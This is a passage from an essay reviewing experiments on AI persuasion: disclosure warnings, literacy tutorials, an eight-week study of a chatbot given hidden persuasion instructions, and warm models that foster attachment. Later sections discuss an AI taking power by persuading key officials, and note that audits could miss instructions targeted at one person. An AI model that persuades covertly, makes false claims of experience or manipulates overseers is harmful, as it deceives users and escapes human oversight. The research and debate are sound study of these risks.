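The warning also works only if people notice it. At the end of the survey, 79% of those shown the disclosure of intent remembered it. In an unplanned analysis, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.57 points among people who noticed it. If those people would otherwise have moved 13.1 points, about a third of the persuasive effect remained.

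The card combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim, so it is unclear which part mattered most. The instruction to hide the aim could be enough to make people suspicious. Participants also had to complete two rounds before they could leave, whereas someone who read such a card outside an experiment could close the window and avoid the persuasion entirely.

### A general warning about motives

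A warning may work without describing a particular chatbot's aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand warned Americans that language models can make unintended errors but can also have goals other than accuracy. The warning said that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present only one side of an issue.

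In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning lowered their final score by 1.81 points (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89) on a scale that combined four questions about housing with a choice of which charity should receive a donation. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift in their opinions by 3.23 points. Also telling people which side the model would argue for reduced it by 3.50 points, which is not significantly different. This suggests that once people know an AI may have an agenda, telling them what it is adds little.

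Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They calculated this by converting the reduction for each topic into a percentage before averaging. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.42 points by which unwarned people moved on average. The second experiment split people across 15 topics and three conditions, with only about 27 people in each group, so the percentages for individual topics are unreliable.

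These figures could also understate the share of real persuasion that the warning removed, because some of the 8.42 points was probably extreme answers drifting towards the middle, which a warning wouldn't prevent. The warning clearly helped, but "half" is a rougher estimate than the confidence interval implies.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100. People seem to have become more careful in a political conversation without deciding that AI is useless. An employer would want the same from staff who use AI every day.

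### Warnings of political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view in three rounds of conversation, under instructions to remain truthful. Before it began, people saw one of four things:

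- nothing
- a warning that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed
- the same partisan warning, plus facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 with the longer one, which are drops 23% and 28% smaller than without a warning. The warning with no stated direction had no detectable effect.

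| Content of the warning | Experiment | Share of the unwarned effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this message | Gallegos and colleagues | about 100% |
| This chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | about 100% |
| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | about 98% |
| This AI leans towards the party you oppose | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 77% |
| The same, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 72% |
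| AI can have motives and may try to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 54% |
| This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 50% |

The experiments used different models, topics and scales, so small differences between the rows mean little. Of the two general warnings, the one that failed described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, while the one that worked mentioned motives and manipulation. People may need to suspect a purpose, not just errors, before they start to resist.

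The partisan warnings probably also worked by making people defend their political side. After the longer warning, people wrote and argued more. They did not become more dismissive, which suggests they were resisting the arguments rather than ignoring them. The effect did not differ detectably between people who said they knew the topic well and those who said they didn't.

In this experiment, though, the AI argued for the view that experts hold. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their mistaken belief, but after the longer partisan warning only 22.1% did. A warning can therefore also keep people from giving up a false belief. To show that a warning improves judgement, an experiment would have to randomly vary whether the AI argues for the right or the wrong answer, and find that the warning reduces persuasion more when the AI argues for the wrong one.

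### Playing the part of a model in training

Education might have a broader effect than a warning about one conversation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model being trained. They predict the next word in a sentence, imitate example answers, and choose whichever of two acceptable replies earns a higher reward. They also write a persuasive message and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

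In the experiment, 141 people completed the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with a version of GPT-4o that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them by any means, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of giving in by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%).

A 42% fall in the odds is a smaller fall in the number of people persuaded. Among people who had watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the model that was trying to get their money. If the tutorial had its average effect there, the odds would fall from 0.324 ÷ 0.676 ≈ 0.48 to 0.48 × 0.58 ≈ 0.28, and the share who paid would be

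0.28 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 22%.

About two thirds of the model's success would therefore remain. The participants also knew the payments were imaginary, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with real money at risk.

It is unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who gave in. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount after the tutorial and the video, so lower trust doesn't explain the difference either. Perhaps composing a persuasive message made people better at recognising one, a skill the questionnaire would not have measured well.

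The tutorial made people less likely to comply with honest requests as well as manipulative ones, though there are some signs that they still distinguished between the two. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had completed the tutorial gave more to the charity than those who had watched the video ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the manipulative model ($43.18 against $60.82). However, the groups were small and the money was imaginary.

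### Arguing less with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and his colleague Jung in which participants argued less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking with an AI than when they believed they were talking with another participant. They discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. In both groups, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view.

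People argue less with an AI, apparently because they think it cannot change its mind. Many participants in the pilot studies described it as having no real opinions, or a position that its developers had fixed. People argue partly to win someone over, so they have less reason to argue with a partner that will never concede. But arguing also strengthens people's own views by making them think of reasons for them, and people who just listen miss this benefit.

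Three further results support the explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino and Jung told people that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked people to try to persuade their partner. It also shrank when people received only a single message, because they had no chance to argue with either source. This last result agrees with Gallegos and colleagues, who found that readers responded similarly to a message whether they thought an AI or a human had written it.

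Distrust of machines can protect people, because those who suspect that a chatbot is pursuing a goal have a reason to look for flaws in its arguments. But it can also leave them exposed, since they may dismiss the chatbot as a mere program that isn't worth answering and never test its claims. An experienced debater who would challenge every claim from a human opponent could let the same claims pass when they come from a chatbot.

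Other experiments have not found the same pattern. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes one with nearly 1,000 people, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes another, by Ballot and colleagues, in which 554 people discussed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Their belief in these theories fell further when they thought they were talking with a human.

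The difference may come from the topics. Few people have a strong opinion about when to exercise, so a small change in their motivation to argue could decide whether they argue at all. People who believe a conspiracy theory may defend it against anyone, in which case the other side's credibility could matter more. If so, the tendency to argue less with machines is probably a real weakness on subjects people don't care much about, but this is less certain for subjects they have thought about for years. The supposed human's status could matter too. A researcher interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind* found that people changed their beliefs more when they thought the AI was a human expert, whereas Tomaino and Jung's participants thought they were talking with an ordinary person.

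Arguing back also has a drawback, because it shows the AI which objections to answer. But in the British disclosure experiment, people who knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them wrote slightly more messages than those with no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0 on average) and still changed their views only half as much. The protection they gained from being on guard outweighed any help their replies gave the chatbot.

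### Warned volunteers and habitual sceptics

A habitual sceptic may already assume, without being warned, that an AI is trying to persuade them. Suppose a balanced adviser would argue for a policy 60% of the time if it were good and 20% of the time if it were bad. Hearing this adviser argue for the policy should triple a listener's odds that it is good. The same argument from a hired persuader should leave those odds unchanged, because the persuader would make it whether the policy was good or bad.

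Someone who is undecided and takes the chatbot for a balanced adviser would move from 50% to 75%. A sceptic who is also undecided, but thinks there is a 90% chance that it is a hired persuader, would multiply her odds by

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.04,

and move only to 51%. A warning that both of them believed would prevent a 25-point shift in the trusting person and a one-point shift in the sceptic. The benefit to ordinary volunteers therefore doesn't show how far an unwarned sceptic would move, or how much a warning would help her. (Real arguments also contain facts, and a true fact keeps some value even when a persuader has selected it, so the shift that remained after the warnings was not necessarily a mistake.)

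Evidence is mixed on whether lasting traits help people resist AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand cite two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI changed their views less after talking with it, and in the physics experiments people who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted better. But in the tutorial experiment by Fan and colleagues, people who rated their own AI expertise higher were not significantly harder to persuade, and those who reported more experience with persuasion gave in more often. These findings are all correlations. It is also unclear whether "experience with persuasion" mostly meant recognising it or falling for it.

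Warnings may also fade, unlike a sceptical habit. These experiments tested people's resistance in the same session as the warning or tutorial. A fifth of those who saw the disclosure of intent did not remember it by the end of the survey. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect people who see such a card every day could get used to it. At the American hospital, even a recent security course made little difference to clicking.

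A persuader can also respond to a warning. The chatbot in the disclosure experiment had no information about the card, but one that did could admit its aim, concede a few weaknesses in its case and perhaps regain some trust. The researchers also wrote an honest card, whereas a company might describe its chatbot's purpose misleadingly. Someone using a chatbot to manipulate people would probably show no card at all, and the target would have to become suspicious without help.

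## One open conversation compared with eight weeks of covert influence

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could influence its users much more subtly by telling its chatbot to favour one side of an issue whenever the subject came up naturally, and keeping this up for months without disclosing it. Velez and colleagues tested how well this works and compared it with a single conversation, the format most persuasion experiments use.

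### A chatbot with a hidden goal

The researchers built their own chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, like commercial chatbots. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another AI could have it summarise their preferences for the new chatbot to follow. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks with the chatbot, such as planning trips, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Unlike people in a typical survey experiment, participants were already familiar with the chatbot when the persuasion began.

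In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

- *Covert* (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- *Open* (632 people): the chatbot had no such instructions, but the final survey included one conversation in which an AI argued directly against the person's view.
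- *Control* (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instructions, and the conversation in the final survey was about autumn.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have fixed views on it and a chatbot has a reason to mention it in everyday conversations about jobs or money. AI companies might also want to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The covert instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted. If the mention came in the last paragraph of a reply and sounded forced, a second model removed that paragraph before the participant saw it.

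After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved people's views by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as far. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time. In the hypothetical vote, the open conversation produced a swing of 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert arguments, a swing small enough that it could be chance.

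The ten-to-one ratio depends partly on timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. Such effects fade a good deal within months, so a later survey would probably have found a smaller gap. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

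Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

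To find out whether rarity explains the whole result, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did encounter the argument. Some mentions did not argue for the assigned side, so they counted only conversations in which the chatbot did. The hidden instructions raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on those people was

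0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. If covert arguments had worked as well as the open conversation on everyone who encountered them, the whole group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD, more than five times what the researchers found. Rarity therefore can't be the only reason the covert arguments had a smaller effect.

The mentions were also very short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The average person in the covert group had about 2.2 conversations that mentioned basic income, or roughly 120 words in eight weeks. The experiment therefore compares a small amount of argument spread over eight weeks with a larger amount delivered in a few minutes.

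Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who encountered more arguments were persuaded more. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to argue its side. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 conversations in which it did so, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. However, the overall result implies an effect of about 0.03 SD per conversation, so the two groups should differ by only about 0.03 SD, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

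Some of the influence may have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after adjusting for exposure. However, these people selected themselves by how they used the chatbot. By a similar count, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about one in nine conversations with an opening, so most of these people had probably not heard the argument that day.

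Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions about a different subject, social media and mental health. It argued to some participants that social media is beneficial and gave others a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss the subject, so the chatbot did not have to wait for it to come up.

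| How people encountered the argument | Movement towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Basic income, covert mentions over eight weeks (whole group) | 0.034 SD |
| The same, among people who encountered the argument | 0.07 SD |
| Social media, hidden goal, in a conversation on the subject | 0.17 SD |
| Basic income, one open conversation | 0.36 SD |
| Basic income, one open conversation (separate online volunteers) | 0.56 SD (DeepSeek V3.2), 0.82 SD (Claude Sonnet 5) |

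The hidden goal had about five times as much effect when people spent a conversation on the topic as when the chatbot mentioned its view in passing. An effect of about 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, and almost none remained after nine weeks. The topics and comparison groups differed, so the ratio is rough.

The online volunteers in the last row moved further than the registered voters did after an open conversation. One possible reason is that the voters had already settled on a view after weeks of answering survey questions about basic income. If so, experiments on people considering a question for the first time will overestimate how far AI can move people who have already thought about it.

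People with stronger views may also have resisted the open conversation better. Its effect was about 0.08 SD smaller for each point between someone's starting view and the middle of the five-point scale, so a person at either end would move about 0.16 SD less than a neutral person. But this pattern was no longer reliable when the researchers left out people who began neutral.

### What users noticed

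The covert persuasion was slightly noticeable. On a five-point agreement scale, people in the covert group scored 0.13 points higher than the control group on whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher on whether it felt biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as other participants did and sent it about as many messages.

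These differences in averages are small, and most users may have noticed nothing. The participants also had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users, because the consent form mentioned persuasive information and the weekly surveys kept asking about basic income.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because stronger persuasion is easier to notice and may drive users away. To test this, they gave the opening messages of 437 covert conversations to a model instructed to persuade openly. A program that predicts which replies users will like scored the covert reply higher than the openly persuasive one in 67% of cases. The researchers also point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

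### Why sustained influence could still be strong

The experiment gives a good estimate of what a cautious company could achieve by adding one political instruction to a general chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about a persuader who is willing to argue at length, return to the subject every day or build a relationship first. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to be more persuasive.

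A professional may give a chatbot far more chances to influence her than these voters did. Suppose someone wants a purchasing manager to favour a particular supplier. If she consults a chatbot every time she compares suppliers, it can favour that supplier in every answer without changing the subject. It might only have to alter her impression of two quotations slightly, without changing her opinion about anything she cares about. Her knowledge of the market would help her catch false figures, but it would help less if the chatbot left out the rival's best figures.

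Relationships are a second route to influence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines how people become attached to a chatbot. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 British adults talk with a version of the model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made some versions warm and others cold using a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal calculations that strengthens or weakens a trait. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences.

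At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the same month, people who talked with a warm version became more attached to it. They were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over time. They also relied on the model slightly more, by 2.7 points on a measure that included acting on its advice, and were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship.

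Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the model less over time but became sadder to leave it. This figure is hard to interpret because people whose answers merely fluctuated would also fall into one of the researchers' four groups. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics.

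Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm versions, not the warmest. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than those versions.

The study contains one example of a belief that changed without any argument, though it did not test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. After a month with a warm version, people's belief that AI is really conscious was 4.9 points higher than after a month with a cold one. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which could be chance. So repeated contact can apparently change a belief that a single conversation does not, at least when the model's behaviour keeps suggesting that belief. The warm versions' claims of lived experience were false, so this is closer to manipulation than to persuasion by reasons.

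*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind project, found little sign that a chatbot gains more influence over its users by remembering them. For five days, 992 people asked a model for advice about their relationships, in daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a description of the person based on a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

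People felt closer to the model each day, rated it as more competent and said they were more willing to take its advice. These changes were mostly similar whether or not the model knew anything about the person. Personalisation even made people less receptive to advice on the first day, perhaps because a stranger who knows personal details seems intrusive. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory had little effect on attachment. But people revealed personal details faster to the version that remembered them, though they didn't report that the conversations were more intimate. Someone could later use those details to manipulate them.

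Akbulut and colleagues had no control group without a chatbot, so some of the daily increases could come from answering the same questions repeatedly. Their results also seem to conflict with the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, in which people felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed. The timing may explain this, because Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly measurement after about five conversations, roughly where Akbulut and colleagues' study ended. Closeness might grow for a few days and then decline as the novelty wears off.

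Neither study compared experienced people with others. The case of the software engineer who fell in love with a chatbot character over several days in 2023 suggests that technical knowledge may not be enough protection. Knowing how chatbots work would have helped him reject a false claim about them, but his attachment did not depend on believing one. This is a single account, and people who talk with a chatbot for a week and feel nothing are unlikely to write about it.

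### Why it is hard to find these effects outside experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues found in the laboratory that AI is more persuasive than human experts in conversation. The writers who disagree most about AI persuasion accept this result but dispute how much it matters.

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, says that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He also thinks the laboratory effects sound more dramatic than they are. He compares a ten-point shift to a customer who is mildly opposed to beer becoming lukewarm about it after talking with the barman, but still preferring white wine.

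Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to put a price on attention. In two experiments with 10,417 people, conversations with the 2025-era models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by advocates and campaigns. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The basic calculation is

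cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one voter to take part ÷ share of participants persuaded.

A model that persuades twice as many participants therefore halves the cost per person persuaded, but it does not make more voters willing to take part. Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, though they expected the risk from chatbots to rise as more people used them.

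Tadepalli looks for effects in the world and finds almost none. His most direct evidence is the campaign whose chatbot got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it texted. Even if every one of those people had moved by 13 points, as volunteers did in the contest with debaters, the average shift among all the targeted voters would have been

0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.2 points.

Tadepalli adds that only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. This suggests that a small minority of voters will talk with a campaign's chatbot for longer than most experiments require. It doesn't show that few people talked for long enough to be persuaded, because an hour is about four times as long as the typical conversation in that contest.

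His other evidence is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, but lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. This counts against the advertisements having caused a large late swing. However, seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with an AI, and the many other influences on an election could easily hide a swing of a point or two.

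Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. They mostly failed to find an audience, which supports the argument about attention but doesn't show what would have happened in a long conversation. The operations also used models from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI could report only the campaigns it detected.

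People seldom bring up politics themselves, though doing so would also solve the attention problem. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote.

Simon and Tadepalli are therefore probably right that current chatbots have had little effect on elections. Their argument is less reassuring about people who use AI at work, because those people have already given the AI their attention. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis or an investor who asks about a company has also chosen the subject.

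### Future models and a few important people

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, agrees with the sceptics that current AI is less persuasive in the real world than in experiments. One sign of this gap is that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models only about as quickly as other office work has, and much more slowly than software engineers have.

The disagreement is about future models. Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to become much better than the best human persuaders soon. Linch's examples are an AI substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, which would not require sentences that work like hypnosis. Such a model would presumably also be better at getting attention and building relationships, which current chatbots seem to do poorly. So the fact that people ignore today's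 campaign chatbots is weak evidence that they would ignore a much better one.

Linch also suspects that experiments understate what existing models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers may try. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from r/ChangeMyView, while AI replies in the secret experiment on the live forum ranked at about the 98th. This gap only weakly supports Linch's suspicion, because the contractors judged the quality of the arguments and the live experiment counted awards. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's method because judgements of a message's persuasiveness rarely match its actual effect. Linch's point about ethics is stronger, since the replies on the live forum included invented personal histories that few ethics committees would approve.

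In a note on the article, Linch now considers superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do AI research without people. Linch changed this estimate after news in November 2026 about how fast AI is accelerating that research.

Linch's main concern is that an AI could use persuasion to take power, for example by making someone believe that all the other generals support a coup. Evidence from elections is a poor guide to a plan like that, which depends on a few people instead of millions. A general or laboratory director who works with an AI every day is already listening to it. The AI can also study her at length, adapt to her, and try different approaches over weeks. An outside audit that sends a chatbot standard questions might never trigger instructions that apply only to conversations with her.

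Persuading a few people is harder in another respect. A shift of one percentage point among a million voters is 10,000 votes, which could decide a close election even if almost everybody votes as they would have anyway. The same average effect wouldn't help someone who needs a particular official to sign an order. They need to change one person's mind by a large amount, and that person probably knows the subject, has a career to lose and can check claims with colleagues, such as a claim that other generals support a coup. None of the experiments on the public measures how often an AI could bring about such a change.

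A powerful persuader might not need to deceive her. Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could be extraordinarily good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever runs the AI. He regards this honest persuasion as the least a very intelligent model could achieve, and manipulation would add to it.

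If he is right, learning to recognise manipulation would not protect an experienced person from some of the most effective persuasion, because it would contain nothing false. She might not need protection herself, since accepting would leave her better off. But an official can benefit from a decision that harms the public, and a purchasing manager can benefit from one that harms her employer. Organisations already use conflict-of-interest rules to deal with human persuaders of this kind, and those rules can apply even when everything the official heard was true.
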